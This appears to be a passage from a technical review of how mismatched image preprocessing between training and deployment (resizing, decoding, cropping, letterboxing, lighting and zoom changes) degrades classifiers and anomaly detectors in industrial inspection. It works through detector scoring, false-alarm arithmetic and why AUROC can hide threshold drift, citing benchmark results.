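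Anti-aliased resizing spreads the weights over more old pixels the more the image shrinks, which amounts to blurring the image before skipping pixels. Each new pixel here draws on eight old ones, with weights of ¼ × (1 − d/4), where d is the distance in old pixels. A scratch on the first pixel of a group is 1.5 pixels from the centre, so it gets a weight of 0.156 and adds 25 levels to that new pixel and 15 to the neighbouring one. A scratch on the second pixel adds 35 and 5. The resized image therefore keeps a faint trace of the scratch wherever it lies.

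Pillow's bilinear method stretches the weights when shrinking an image, while OpenCV's does not. Both libraries call the method "bilinear", so a programmer who replaces one with the other can't tell from the name that they differ. Shocher also shows that halving an image twice generally gives different pixels from shrinking it to a quarter in one step. The hidden resize that Muthu warns about can therefore change the network's input even when the final size is correct.

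### What the small differences cost

*SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark led by researchers at the company SenseTime, puts numbers on these differences. The team trained 26 ImageNet classifiers with one fixed set of software, using NVIDIA's DALI library to decode and resize the pictures. They then tested each network with one component changed. The changes covered:

- four decoders (Pillow, OpenCV, FFmpeg and DALI)
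- 11 resizing methods from Pillow and OpenCV
- a conversion from RGB to YUV, a video colour format, and back
- calculation with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones
- a different rounding rule in pooling layers

The last two are part of the network's own arithmetic, but they often change along with the preprocessing when a model moves from a training server to a small device. The rounding rule matters when the formula for a layer's output size doesn't give a whole number. ResNet-50's pooling layer receives a map 112 positions wide, and the formula gives (112 − 3 + 2)/2 + 1 = 56.5. Some hardware rounds this down to 56, and some rounds it up to 57, which adds a row and column at the border.

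The table shows the loss for four of the networks. MobileNetV2 is a network for phones, MCUNet is a tiny one for microcontrollers, and Swin-Base is a large transformer. Where the team tried several options, the worst one is in brackets.

| Accuracy lost (percentage points) | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | MCUNet | Swin-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with training software (%) | 76.4 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 83.5 |
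| Decoder | 0.98 (0.98) | 1.39 (1.39) | 0.41 (0.42) | 0.11 (0.30) |
| Resizing | 0.75 (1.69) | 1.48 (2.43) | 4.02 (9.31) | 0.21 (1.27) |
| Colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 8-bit numbers | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Pooling rounded up | 1.24 | – | – | – |
| All combined | 3.95 | 5.03 | 9.97 | 3.59 |

Using 16-bit numbers made almost no difference to any network. Within a family, larger networks generally lost less. For example, changing the decoder lowered the smallest ResNet's score by 1.98 points and ResNet-101's by 0.68. This is a drawback for factories, where small networks are attractive because they run on cheap devices.

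The combined figure assumes the most harmful options occur together, so it is close to a worst case. For ResNet-50, it is about the sum of the separate worst losses. It would reduce the network's accuracy to 72.4%, below the 73.6% that the smaller ResNet-34 reaches with matching software. An engineer who chose the larger network for its accuracy could therefore lose the whole benefit in deployment.

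The accuracy lost by changing decoders depends heavily on which two are involved. In a separate experiment, *SysNoise* trained a ResNet-50 on images decoded with Pillow. The model scored 76.43% with both Pillow and OpenCV, so the two decoders' slightly different constants did no measurable harm. With FFmpeg it scored 75.31%.

These are net losses, so they understate how many labels change. If three labels in 100 become wrong and two become right, accuracy falls by one point, but five labels have changed. A factory that compares the old and new systems part by part would see all five changes.

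### Which remedies worked

The *SysNoise* team tried four ways to make networks less sensitive, and three of them disappointed.

The team trained ResNet-50 with several published recipes for data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures. One of them, AugMix, blends differently altered versions of a picture. No recipe helped with all five types of change. The recipes reduced the losses from new decoders and pooling rules but increased those from resizing and lower precision.

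Adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures altered to fool it, did worse. It increased the loss for four of the five types of change. For ResNet-50, it also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 19.2%.

TENT, a form of test-time adaptation, adjusts a network during operation so that its predictions on incoming images become more confident. With TENT, ResNet-50's average accuracy loss from a changed decoder rose from 0.98 to 4.81 points. Its loss from resizing rose from 0.75 to 4.67, and its loss from colour conversion rose from 0.09 to 3.78. The team measured every loss against the accuracy of the unadapted network, so TENT itself probably caused most of the 3.78-point loss. Only plain vision transformers under colour conversion benefited from TENT, gaining at most 0.2 points. The team suggests that the preprocessing differences were too small for adaptation to be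 worth its side effects.

Mixed training worked. The software picks a decoder or resizing method at random for the training pictures, so the network learns from all of them. With mixed decoders, ResNet-50 scored between 76.4% and 76.5% whichever of three decoders the test used. The results for resizing are more informative:

| ResNet-50 accuracy (%), by resizing method in the test | Pillow bilinear | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV bicubic | OpenCV nearest |
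|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 72.1 |
| Trained with OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 76.7 | 76.4 | 75.2 |
| Trained with a random mix | 76.2 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 75.8 |

"Nearest" resizing copies only the closest old pixel, so it aliases badly. A network trained only on Pillow's smooth images lost 4.5 points on images resized this way. A network trained on OpenCV's rougher bilinear images lost only 1.4 points on them, and lost nothing on images resized like its training data. Training with the rougher resizer therefore seems an easy precaution when an engineer doesn't yet know which one the production device will use.

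A station with one camera and one computer has little need for mixed training, because it can use the same decoder and resizer in training and in operation. Matching them gave the best score or close to it in every comparison. Mixed training makes more sense for a company that ships one model to many kinds of device.

### The same object at two sizes

Standard preprocessing causes some mismatches itself. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) reports that the usual ImageNet preprocessing makes objects appear larger to a network in training than in use.

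In training, the software cuts a random region out of each picture and enlarges or shrinks it to K_train pixels, usually 224. For a square picture of side H, call the side of the region σH, where σ is between 0.28 and 1. The scaling factor is then K_train/(σH), and an object r pixels wide in the original picture becomes r × K_train/(σH) pixels wide. In use, the software shrinks the whole picture to K_image pixels, usually 256, before cutting out the centre. Cutting doesn't change the scale, so the object becomes r × K_image/H pixels wide. Dividing the second width by the first cancels both r and H:

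size in use / size in training = σ × K_image / K_train

In a picture 1,000 pixels wide, a connector might be 200 pixels wide. If the random region used in training is half as wide as the picture (σ = 0.5), the connector fills more of the frame and is 90 pixels wide. In use, the same connector is 51 pixels wide, or 0.57 times its training width (0.5 × 256/224). With the smallest region, this ratio falls to 0.32.

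The recipe samples σ² uniformly between its limits, which makes the average σ about 0.71. The average ratio is about 0.8, so objects look about a fifth smaller in use than in training. A convolutional network has to learn each size from examples because it has no built-in way to allow for this difference.

Touvron and colleagues tested the explanation by running a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels on larger pictures. Accuracy was 77.0% at 224 pixels, peaked at 78.4% at 288 and fell to 76.6% at 448. If the ratio of 0.8 alone determined the best size, it would be 224/0.8 = 280, which is close to the measured peak. Beyond that, accuracy falls because larger pictures give larger feature maps, and averaging over them produces values with a different spread from those the final layer was trained on. Retraining only the last layers at the new size corrects this and gave 79.8% accuracy at 320 pixels.

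Retraining a network with the default recipe on pictures of parts builds the same mismatch into the inspection system. Random cropping can also cut the defect out of a picture that is still labeled "defective". Krishnaraj and Chopade avoided both problems at the Bosch station by leaving geometric changes out of training.

*Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) reports that standard preprocessing lowered accuracy on images of cuneiform signs, the wedge-shaped characters on ancient clay tablets. A ResNet-18 identified 58.7% of signs when the images were only resized, but 34.0% with the standard random crops, random mirroring and central crop. Preprocessing changed in both training and testing, so the 25-point difference cannot be attributed to a mismatch alone. Still, signs resemble machined parts in that details near the edge matter and a mirror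 image may be a different sign or part.

### Squashing and letterboxing

Letterboxing avoids squashing a picture whose proportions differ from those of the network's input. The software shrinks the picture until it fits inside the input and fills the rest with a plain colour such as black.

Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, compared the two methods on ultrasound scans. The task is medical rather than industrial, but the comparison isolates the distortion unusually well. Their network outlines a baby's head so that software can measure its circumference. It was trained on hospital images 768 pixels wide and 512 high, and they applied it to scans of 18 patients from a cheap handheld probe, whose images are 987 wide and 1,424 high. Direct resizing squashes these images to less than half their proper height relative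 to their width.

| Preprocessing | Average error (mm) | Variation between five trained networks (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct resizing | 49.45 | 12.03 |
| Letterboxing | 16.59 | 0.57 |
| Letterboxing, then a second pass on a crop around the head | 16.12 | 0.62 |

The average head measured 312 mm, so direct resizing was off by about 16%, and it underestimated every patient's measurement. The error came from the network drawing the outline in the wrong place, since the measuring software reversed the squashing before it measured. The network had trained on rotated and rescaled heads, but never on squashed ones.

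Letterboxing shrinks the scan to 355 of the 768 columns, so the network receives a less detailed image of the head. The second pass restored that detail but improved the result by only 0.47 mm, which suggests that the lost resolution mattered little here. It could matter much more for a hairline crack. Distortion caused most of the error from direct resizing, but letterboxing still left the error at seven times the 2.34 mm that the networks achieved on hospital images, so plenty of other differences between the two devices remained.

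Squashing does not cause this harm when the training pictures are squashed in the same way. The Bosch software squashes every needle slightly, both in training and in operation. If a programmer switched the line to letterboxing, each picture would fill only 179 of the 224 rows, and every needle would have proportions absent from the training pictures.

Correcting one fault can also expose another. When Shi and Gong turned sideways portrait photographs upright, as a correct EXIF tag would, one 3D model's accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.66. Its loader stretches every photograph to the shape of the first one in the set, and the upright portraits no longer had that shape. For sets with mixed shapes, they recommend padding the photographs instead of cropping or stretching them.

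### Tests on inspection images

Few studies have directly tested a preprocessing mismatch on factory images. Recent inspection studies mostly change a setting in both training and operation, which shows how much the choice matters but not what happens when the two differ. Schönfeld and colleagues, for instance, found that one type of detector's average detection score differed by five points between two combinations of such settings.

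Resolution has received the most attention. *RADIOlogy* (2026) describes an anomaly detector that needs no training on the parts it inspects. Its average AUROC across seven industrial datasets was 89.6% with images 224 pixels wide, 92.6% at 448 and 93.0% at 512. Because this detector has no training image size to match, the three-point difference between 224 and 448 also roughly estimates how much AUROC an inspection line would lose if its software supplied the smaller images by mistake.

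Detectors that do learn from good parts react less predictably to changes in image size. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) reports results for 12 categories of industrial images at three sizes. PatchCore, which compares patch features with those of good parts, improved from 88.3% at 128 pixels to 91.6% at 256 and 94.1% at 512. Reverse distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's features on good parts, rose from 87.2% to 90.7% and then dropped to 82.5%. Higher resolution can therefore improve one detector and worsen another, even after both are retrained for it.

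## How does a changed image of a good part become a false anomaly label?

A changed image of a good part causes a false alarm if its anomaly score rises above the threshold. How far the score rises depends on how the detector compares the image with images of good parts. Some detectors compare each feature only with features at the same position in those images, while others compare it with features at any position.

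### Scoring by distance

The first section outlined how a detector scores an image by its distance from good ones. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, give the details for PatchCore, a common detector of this kind, which works in four steps:

1. It takes the feature maps from two middle layers of the pretrained network. For an image 224 pixels wide, the finer map has 28 × 28 positions, which gives 784 patches, one every 8 pixels. The software averages the values around each position to form that patch's features.
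2. Before operation starts, it does the same for the good training images and stores their vectors in a memory bank.
3. For each patch of a new image, it finds the nearest stored vector. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, so the vectors (3, 1) and (0, 5) are √(9 + 16) = 5 apart.
4. It takes the largest of the 784 distances as the basis of the image's anomaly score.

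Scoring an image by its largest patch distance makes the detector sensitive to a small scratch, but it also means that the detector can flag a good part as anomalous because of one unfamiliar patch. If each patch independently had a 1 in 78,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, about 1% of good images would cause a false alarm. If a change in the images made each patch ten times as likely to exceed it, the rate would be nearly 10%, and at a hundred times it would be 63%. Real patches overlap and aren't independent, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.

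*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports that a memory bank built from 200 to 300 training images holds about 200,000 vectors. PatchCore keeps a small share of them, chosen so that every discarded vector has a kept one nearby. On MVTec AD, Roth and colleagues measured an AUROC of 99.0% when keeping 1% of the vectors and 99.1% when keeping 25%. PatchCore also takes the largest distance between a test patch and its nearest stored patch, and multiplies it by a factor that is higher when that stored patch is unusual, so a good part with a rare but harmless feature gets a higher anomaly score.

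### Where the detector searches

Several detectors use the same basic formula. If x(h, w) is the vector at row h and column w of the new image, and t(a, b) is a vector from a good training image, the patch's score is

A(h, w) = min ‖x(h, w) − t(a, b)‖

and the image's score is the largest A(h, w). The minimum runs over all the training images (or the vectors kept from them) and over a set of allowed positions (a, b). The detectors differ in that set:

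- **Same position:** a = h and b = w. Schönfeld and colleagues describe a detector called SPADE in this way.
- **Local window:** a and b lie within a few steps of h and w. This is their own design, LWinNN. Its standard window is 7 × 7 positions, so it reaches three steps in each direction.
- **Any position:** PatchCore searches its whole bank, wherever the stored patches came from.

The original SPADE, described in *Sub-Image Anomaly Detection with Deep Pyramid Correspondences* (Cohen and Hoshen, 2020), first scores the whole image by its average squared distance from the most similar good images, 50 of them for MVTec AD. If that score is too high, SPADE compares each location with every location in those 50 images to find the defect. The same-position rule comes from the version that Schönfeld and colleagues rebuilt for their tests, and the results below apply to that version.

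PaDiM also ties features to positions, but it summarises the good images instead of storing them. Defard, Setkov and colleagues (2020), in *PaDiM*, fit one Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the training vectors at each position. The curve has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The patch's score is the Mahalanobis distance:

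M = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

With a single feature, this is |x − μ|/σ, the number of standard deviations from the mean. *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) explains that the same deviation therefore gives a larger value in a direction where good parts barely vary.

### A part that moves by two patches

A simplified image with one row of 11 patches, each described by a single number, shows the difference. The background has the value 0, and the part covers three patches with the values 4, 9 and 6. Bumping the camera then shifts the part two patches to the right in the image. For PaDiM, the example assumes a standard deviation of 1 where the part normally lies and 0.5 in the background.

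| | Eleven patches | Image score |
|---|---|---|
| Good training image | 0 0 0 4 9 6 0 0 0 0 0 | – |
| Same part, moved | 0 0 0 0 0 4 9 6 0 0 0 | – |
| Patch scores, same position | 0 0 0 4 9 2 9 6 0 0 0 | 9 |
| Patch scores, PaDiM | 0 0 0 4 9 2 18 12 0 0 0 | 18 |
| Patch scores, window of seven | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Patch scores, any position | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

The same-position search compares the brightest patch of the part with the empty background and gives the patch a score of 9. PaDiM's highest score, 18, comes from the same patch, because the training images hardly varied there. The two scores are in different units, so each has to be compared with its own detector's threshold. The other two searches find exact matches.

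If the part moves four patches instead, its last patch no longer has a match within the window. The nearest value in the window is 0, so LWinNN's score rises to 6, while PatchCore's stays at 0.

Real matches are less exact than this. LWinNN's patches are about 4 pixels apart, so a shift of two patches is about 8 pixels, but the deepest layer it uses has a total stride of 16. An 8-pixel shift therefore changes the values in that layer's feature map instead of only moving them, as the skipped-pixel examples in the second section showed. Searching over all positions reduces the rise in score but does not remove it.

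The wider search may also cause PatchCore to pass a correct component in the wrong place, because the component can match an entry elsewhere in the bank.

### A part that turns

When a part turns, its feature values change, so searching more positions may not help. For example, suppose two filters describe a patch, one for vertical edges and one for horizontal edges. The side of an upright needle gives the vector (450, 0). After a quarter turn that puts the bright side of the edge on the horizontal filter's positive side, the same edge gives (0, 450), a distance of about 636 from the original vector.

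PatchCore can still find a close match if good parts have a similar horizontal edge somewhere, such as at the needle's tip. If none do, the turned edge gets a high score wherever the software searches. Schönfeld and colleagues conclude that, in general, correcting positions after feature extraction can only compensate for shifts. To compensate for a turn, the software has to straighten the image first or use features that tolerate turning.

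Variation in the training images can make PaDiM more tolerant, but it also makes defects harder to detect. Suppose half the good images have the value 0 at some position and the other half have 9, because the parts lie at different angles. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of about 4.5, so every good part scores 1. A defect with the value 4.5, which no good part has, scores 0. *SoftPatch+* (2024) notes that one Gaussian per position can't handle misaligned images such as the screws in MVTec AD.

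Defard and colleagues measured the effect of such variation by rotating MVTec AD images by up to 10 degrees and cropping them at random positions. They changed both the training and the test images, so the experiment measures the effect of varied placement, not of a mismatch between the two sets. PaDiM's AUROC for finding defective pixels fell from 97.5% to 92.2%, and SPADE's fell from 96.5% to 87.2%. Detectors therefore find defects less reliably when the placement of parts varies, even if it varies in the training images too.

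### How much the search matters in ordinary tests

Schönfeld and colleagues compared the approaches on unaltered images, using the same small network, ResNet-18, to extract features for every approach. Their version of SPADE also uses the largest patch score as the image score. EfficientAD is a newer detector that trains a "student" network to match a "teacher" network's features on good parts, so that the two networks' features differ on defects.

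| Image-level AUROC (%) | MVTec AD | VisA | VisA: Capsules | VisA: Macaroni2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE, same position | 86.5 | 84.9 | 58.3 | 67.6 |
| PaDiM | 88.2 | 82.4 | 62.6 | 67.2 |
| LWinNN, 7 × 7 window | 98.2 | 95.3 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| PatchCore, any position | 96.8 | 93.0 | 75.0 | 80.8 |
| EfficientAD | 98.7 | 97.2 | 89.3 | 95.0 |

Allowing a shift of three patches raised the average score on both datasets by more than 10 points compared with searching only the same position. Most categories gained little from windows wider than 5 × 5, although a 5 × 5 window tolerates shifts of only about 4% of the image's width. Schönfeld and colleagues conclude that parts in these datasets rarely move further than that. A high score on MVTec AD is therefore weak evidence that a detector will tolerate a badly bumped camera.

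Capsules and Macaroni2 are the hard cases because each picture contains several objects lying at different angles. LWinNN scored 82.6% on Macaroni2 and 97.9% on Macaroni1, which shows a similar product. This 15-point gap is consistent with position-based patch matching helping little when objects are rotated, though the defects may also differ in difficulty. PatchCore did worse than LWinNN on both hard categories, even though it searches for matches at all positions. EfficientAD did best, possibly because its student network learns to imitate the objects' features in all their orientations, as Schönfeld and colleagues suggest.

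### Preprocessing choices inside the detector

The five-point difference at the end of the previous section comes from the same study, which tested four settings in LWinNN, this time with a 5 × 5 window. Two settings apply to the image and determine whether its pixel values are scaled with ImageNet's mean and standard deviation and whether resizing keeps its proportions. The other two apply inside the detector and determine whether each patch's features are averaged with those of its neighbours and how the smaller feature maps are enlarged. The best combination had an average detection score of 96.34%, and its opposite had 91.22%.

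Averaging neighbouring features helped most, and scaling the pixel values raised the average from 93.3% to 94.2%. Each pipeline used the same settings for training and test images, so none of these figures measures the effect of a mismatch. If a factory built the memory bank with one setting and inspected parts with another, nearly every patch of every image could move away from the bank, and performance could drop by much more than these differences.

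Such a mismatch is easy to create because published detectors handle scaling differently. Schönfeld and colleagues checked 11 papers on industrial anomaly detection. Of the seven that came with code, four used the standard scaling, two did not, and one had the line commented out. Only one of the four without code mentioned the scaling. An engineer who builds the bank with one project's code and writes the production software from another paper could easily leave the scaling out.

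### A classifier has to choose a known label

A supervised classifier mislabels images differently, because it does not measure their distance from good images. For each class, its last layer multiplies every feature by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. The class with the highest total becomes the label, even when the image is unlike the training images.

Suppose a needle classifier uses two features, f for straight vertical edges and g for slanted ones. Its total for *OK* is 2f − 2g + 0.3, and its total for *Bad* is the negative of that. An upright good needle with f = 1 and g = 0 has totals of 2.3 and −2.3, which the usual conversion to probabilities turns into 99% for *OK*. If the image is sideways and both features drop to zero, only the constants remain, so the totals are 0.3 and −0.3 and the probability of *OK* is 65%. A bent needle would get the same probabilities if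 its features also dropped to zero.

If the sideways edge triggers the slant feature a little, with g = 0.5, the totals become −0.7 and 0.7, and the classifier rejects the good needle. The classifier can therefore err in either direction, depending on weights that training never adjusted for sideways needles. With a distance-based detector, an unfamiliar image usually gets a higher score, so the typical error is a false alarm. But blur can erase a scratch and lower the score of a defective part.

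### From higher scores to false alarms

A small rise in scores can cause many false alarms, because the threshold usually lies where the scores of good parts become rare. If these scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a false alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of 2.70, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If a new lamp then adds k standard deviations to every score, the false alarm rate becomes 1 − Φ(2.33 − k), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean.

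The table applies this to a batch of 10,000 parts, 50 defective and 9,950 good. The last column assumes the detector catches all 50 defects.

| Rise in scores | False alarm rate | Good parts rejected | Share of rejects that are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100 | 33% |
| 0.15 (half a standard deviation) | 3.4% | 340 | 13% |
| 0.30 (one) | 9.2% | 920 | 5% |
| 0.60 (two) | 37% | 3,700 | 1.3% |

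A rise of 0.30 is only 15% of the average score, but it makes false alarms nine times as common. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms, but the same rise then multiplies them by a larger factor. If the threshold initially allows a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the rise increases that rate to 1.8%, which is 18 times as high.

These results depend on the bell curve, which is a convenient assumption. An anomaly score is the largest of many distances, and such values often have a longer upper tail. The Gumbel distribution is a standard model for them. With the threshold again set for a false alarm rate of 1%, it gives a rate of 3.6% if scores rise by one standard deviation and 12% if they rise by two. The batch would then have about 350 or 1,220 false alarms, far fewer than with the bell curve but still several times the original 100. An engineer who wants a figure for a particular line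 should therefore use its recorded scores instead of a formula.

Even the initial 1% false alarm rate is uncertain if the threshold comes from few images. If an engineer sets it at the highest score among 150 held-back good images, there is a 22% chance (0.99¹⁵⁰) that all of them score below the level that 1% of good parts exceed. In that case, the threshold is too low and the true false alarm rate is above 1%. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculates that reducing this risk below 5% takes at least 299 good images.

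This calculation works for any distribution of scores, but it assumes that later images come from the same distribution as the 299. Deng states that the guarantee does not cover changed imaging conditions. Similarly, *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) observes that detectors built from only a few good images rank images well, but that their raw scores have no certified false alarm rate.

### Why AUROC can hide the problem

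AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so the dimmer lamp in the first section left it unchanged. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that any change that preserves the ranking has the same result, even if it shifts some scores more than others, but whether a score crosses a threshold depends on its actual value.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many defects, even when the images haven't changed. Deng tested a detector that used DINOv2 features on ISP-AD, a collection of production defects photographed with three optical methods. With one method, the average AUROC was 97.4%, but the detector caught only 70.7% of the small point defects at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10%. Across three random splits of the images, AUROC varied by about 0.6 points, while the share of point defects caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

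Surveillance video gives a more extreme example, though with weaker detectors. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports a median of 26,406 false alarms per hour of video (36,000 frames at ten frames a second) when the threshold catches 90% of anomalous frames. These detectors were trained and tested on video from the same dataset.

To see how an image change affects AUROC, suppose the scores of defective parts also follow a bell curve, centred three standard deviations above the curve for good parts. The threshold again gives a 1% false alarm rate before the change. In three separate cases, the change raises the scores of none, half or all of the images by two standard deviations. Good and defective parts are equally likely to be affected.

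| Images affected | AUROC | False alarm rate | Defects caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 1% | 75% |
| Half | 93.2% | 19% | 87% |
| All | 98.3% | 37% | 99.6% |

AUROC falls only when half the images are affected, because affected good parts can then score higher than unaffected defective ones. When every image is affected, AUROC returns to its original value, but the false alarm rate is nearly twice as high as when half are affected. An engineer who watched only AUROC would therefore miss the case with more false alarms. The share of defects caught also rises after the change, but only because the detector rejects more parts overall, good and defective.

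A change that affects every image can lower AUROC because the same shift doesn't increase every distance by the same amount. Suppose a good part's worst patch is 1 unit from the memory bank and a defective part's is 3. A new lamp then moves both patches by 4 units at right angles to their original deviations. By Pythagoras, the distances become √(1 + 16), or about 4.1, and √(9 + 16), or 5. The defective part still scores higher, but the gap has shrunk from 2 units to 0.9. If the lamp flickers and moves the good part's patch by 5 units and the defective part's by 3, the distances become about 5.1 and 4.2, and the good part gets the higher anomaly score.

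*Renormaly* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a change acts on every image's features in the same reversible way, the best possible detector can still separate good from defective parts as well as before, but that some of this ability may be permanently lost if the effect varies from image to image. A real detector can lose accuracy in either case because it still compares the changed features with those from images of good parts taken under the old conditions.

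AUROC can show a uniform rise in scores if it is computed across conditions. *MIMII DG* (2022), a test collection of machine sounds, is meant for detectors that use one threshold under both familiar and changed conditions, so it compares the good recordings from each condition with the defective recordings from both. In the bell-curve example, this gives an AUROC of 87% for good parts under the changed conditions, whereas comparing them only with defective parts under the same conditions would still give 98.3%.

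## How large are the losses measured on inspection images?

Anomaly detectors can lose much of their accuracy when test images are darker or smaller. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, found this on MVTec LOCO, the dataset with missing and misplaced components. Two of the best detectors lost 30 and 34 points of AUROC, and PatchCore lost 10. In tests on other datasets, some with real changes of camera and lighting, PatchCore lost between 0 and 50 points.

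### Darker and smaller images

Efe and Temizel kept the good test images and the logical anomalies, and left out the scratches and dents. Each test image then received one of seven conditions at random, with equal probability:

- no change
- every pixel value multiplied by 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4, which darkens the image
- the image shrunk by 5%, 10% or 15%, with its outermost pixels repeated to fill the frame

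They altered the full-size images before each detector's own preprocessing and averaged the results over 100 random assignments. None of the changes adds, removes or moves a component relative to the others, so the correct verdict on every part stays the same. The zoom-outs are modest. An object's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera, so the 5% step is like moving a camera from 1 metre away to 1.05 metres, and the 15% step to 1.18 metres.

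CSAD, SALAD and LogSAD specialise in logical anomalies. CSAD divides the image into components and compares them with those of good images, and SALAD adds a check on the overall composition. LogSAD combines stored features with matching rules that a language model helped write.

| Image-level AUROC (%) | Unaltered | Mixed conditions | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 68.1 | 29.6 |
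| SALAD | 96.4 | 62.3 | 34.1 |
| LogSAD | 89.2 | 73.9 | 15.3 |
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 65.7 | 9.7 |

PatchCore's loss is small partly because it started only 25 points above chance. It lost 38% of that margin, while CSAD lost 62% of its margin and SALAD lost 74%.

Efe and Temizel also scored each condition separately, which separates the lighting change from the geometric one.

| AUROC (%) | CSAD | SALAD | LogSAD | PatchCore |
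|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.7 | 96.4 | 89.2 | 75.4 |
| 20% darker | 92.2 | 89.4 | 87.5 | 75.4 |
| 40% darker | 82.0 | 78.0 | 84.0 | 74.3 |
| 60% darker | 74.4 | 80.8 | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| 5% smaller | 74.7 | 94.7 | 75.7 | 67.2 |
| 10% smaller | 64.8 | 87.3 | 67.6 | 62.8 |
| 15% smaller | 61.9 | 83.4 | 70.5 | 57.3 |

Shrinking the image by 5% hurt CSAD about as much as reducing brightness by 60%, possibly because CSAD checks how its components fill each region, and cutting width and height by 5% removes almost 10% of a component's area (0.95² = 0.90). PatchCore was barely affected by darkening but lost 18 points at the strongest zoom-out.

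SALAD seems to tolerate zooming out, but the test favoured it because part of SALAD never received the zoomed-out images. The program that maps an image's composition for SALAD is not public, so Efe and Temizel had to use maps that SALAD's developers had made from the unaltered images.

The two tables together show how much of each loss comes from drifting scores. CSAD averaged 75.0% when each of the six altered conditions was tested separately, a loss of 22.7 points, and mixing the conditions lowered its score by another 6.9 points. SALAD lost 10.8 points in the separate tests and another 23.3 when the conditions were mixed. A separate threshold for each condition could recover much of SALAD's loss but little of CSAD's, because CSAD no longer ranks the parts properly even within a single condition.

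At the strongest settings, both detectors scored most good parts higher than they had scored the median defective part in unaltered images. A threshold that caught half of the defects in unaltered images would therefore reject most good parts at these settings.

### A classifier trained on invented defects

Efe and Temizel built a classifier that lost less than one point in the same mixed test. To train it, a person describes a correct product, such as a box with exactly one pushpin in each of 15 compartments. The language model GPT-5 generates 20 ways to violate that description, such as two pushpins in one compartment, and an image editor, Gemini 3 Pro Image, applies one of them to each good training image. A person discards the failed edits, and the classifier learns to separate the good images from each type of violation. Its anomaly score is one minus the total probability it assigns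 to the good classes, so it doesn't depend on distances from stored images.

| AUROC (%) | Unaltered | Mixed conditions | 60% darker | 15% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with brightness changes and zoom-outs | 94.9 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 93.0 |
| Trained without either | 93.2 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 91.0 |

The second version's result matters more because the first version was trained on changes covering the same ranges as the test, so its stability could just reflect that training. The second version had no such training and still lost only 0.7 points.

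It is not clear why the classifier is so stable. Efe and Temizel suggest that the network compares evidence that a part is good with evidence of a violation, and that it learned both from pictures taken under the same conditions, so a darker image affects both equally. But the classifier also differs from the other methods in its pretrained network (a ConvNeXt with weights from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2) and in its training, which included mirroring, quarter turns, blur and noise. The experiment does not separate the effects of these differences. On unaltered images, the better version scored 1.5 points below SALAD and 2.8 below CSAD, so one of those two may still be a better choice for a line with very steady imaging.

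### Mixed disturbances on industrial images

In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, researchers from the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chipmaker Intel tested eight detectors on a wider range of changes, using 12 product categories from three collections. VAD covers one product with more than 20 types of real defect, BTAD comes from industrial camera systems, and the images chosen from Real-IAD show eight products that people damaged in a laboratory.

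The team altered every test image in one or two of three ways:

- camera quality: blur or noise
- lighting: shadows, or brightness, contrast and colour strength between half and one and a half times the original
- camera position: a rotation of up to 5 degrees, a crop that kept 80% to 100% of the image, or a perspective distortion

The last two columns of the table give the share of good parts that the detector passes when its threshold lets through 2% of the defective ones.

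| | AUROC, unaltered (%) | AUROC, altered (%) | Good parts passed, unaltered (%) | Good parts passed, altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 | 74.4 | 40.9 | 14.2 |
| MMR | 91.2 | 65.2 | 44.4 | 17.3 |
| Reverse distillation | 90.7 | 48.6 | 44.7 | 2.0 |
| CSFlow | 87.9 | 59.4 | 37.1 | 3.6 |
| MSFlow | 87.9 | 53.6 | 38.4 | 5.2 |
| GLASS | 86.3 | 55.9 | 28.8 | 5.8 |

Reverse distillation fell to chance level. The team suspects that the cause is the first block of the method's feature network, which PatchCore does not use. This is plausible because early layers respond to fine detail, which blur and noise change most.

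Of 1,000 good parts, PatchCore would pass 409 before the changes and 142 after. Even the second figure holds only if someone resets the threshold using known defects from the altered images. A factory that kept its old threshold would get a different mix of rejected good parts and missed defects, probably with more rejects.

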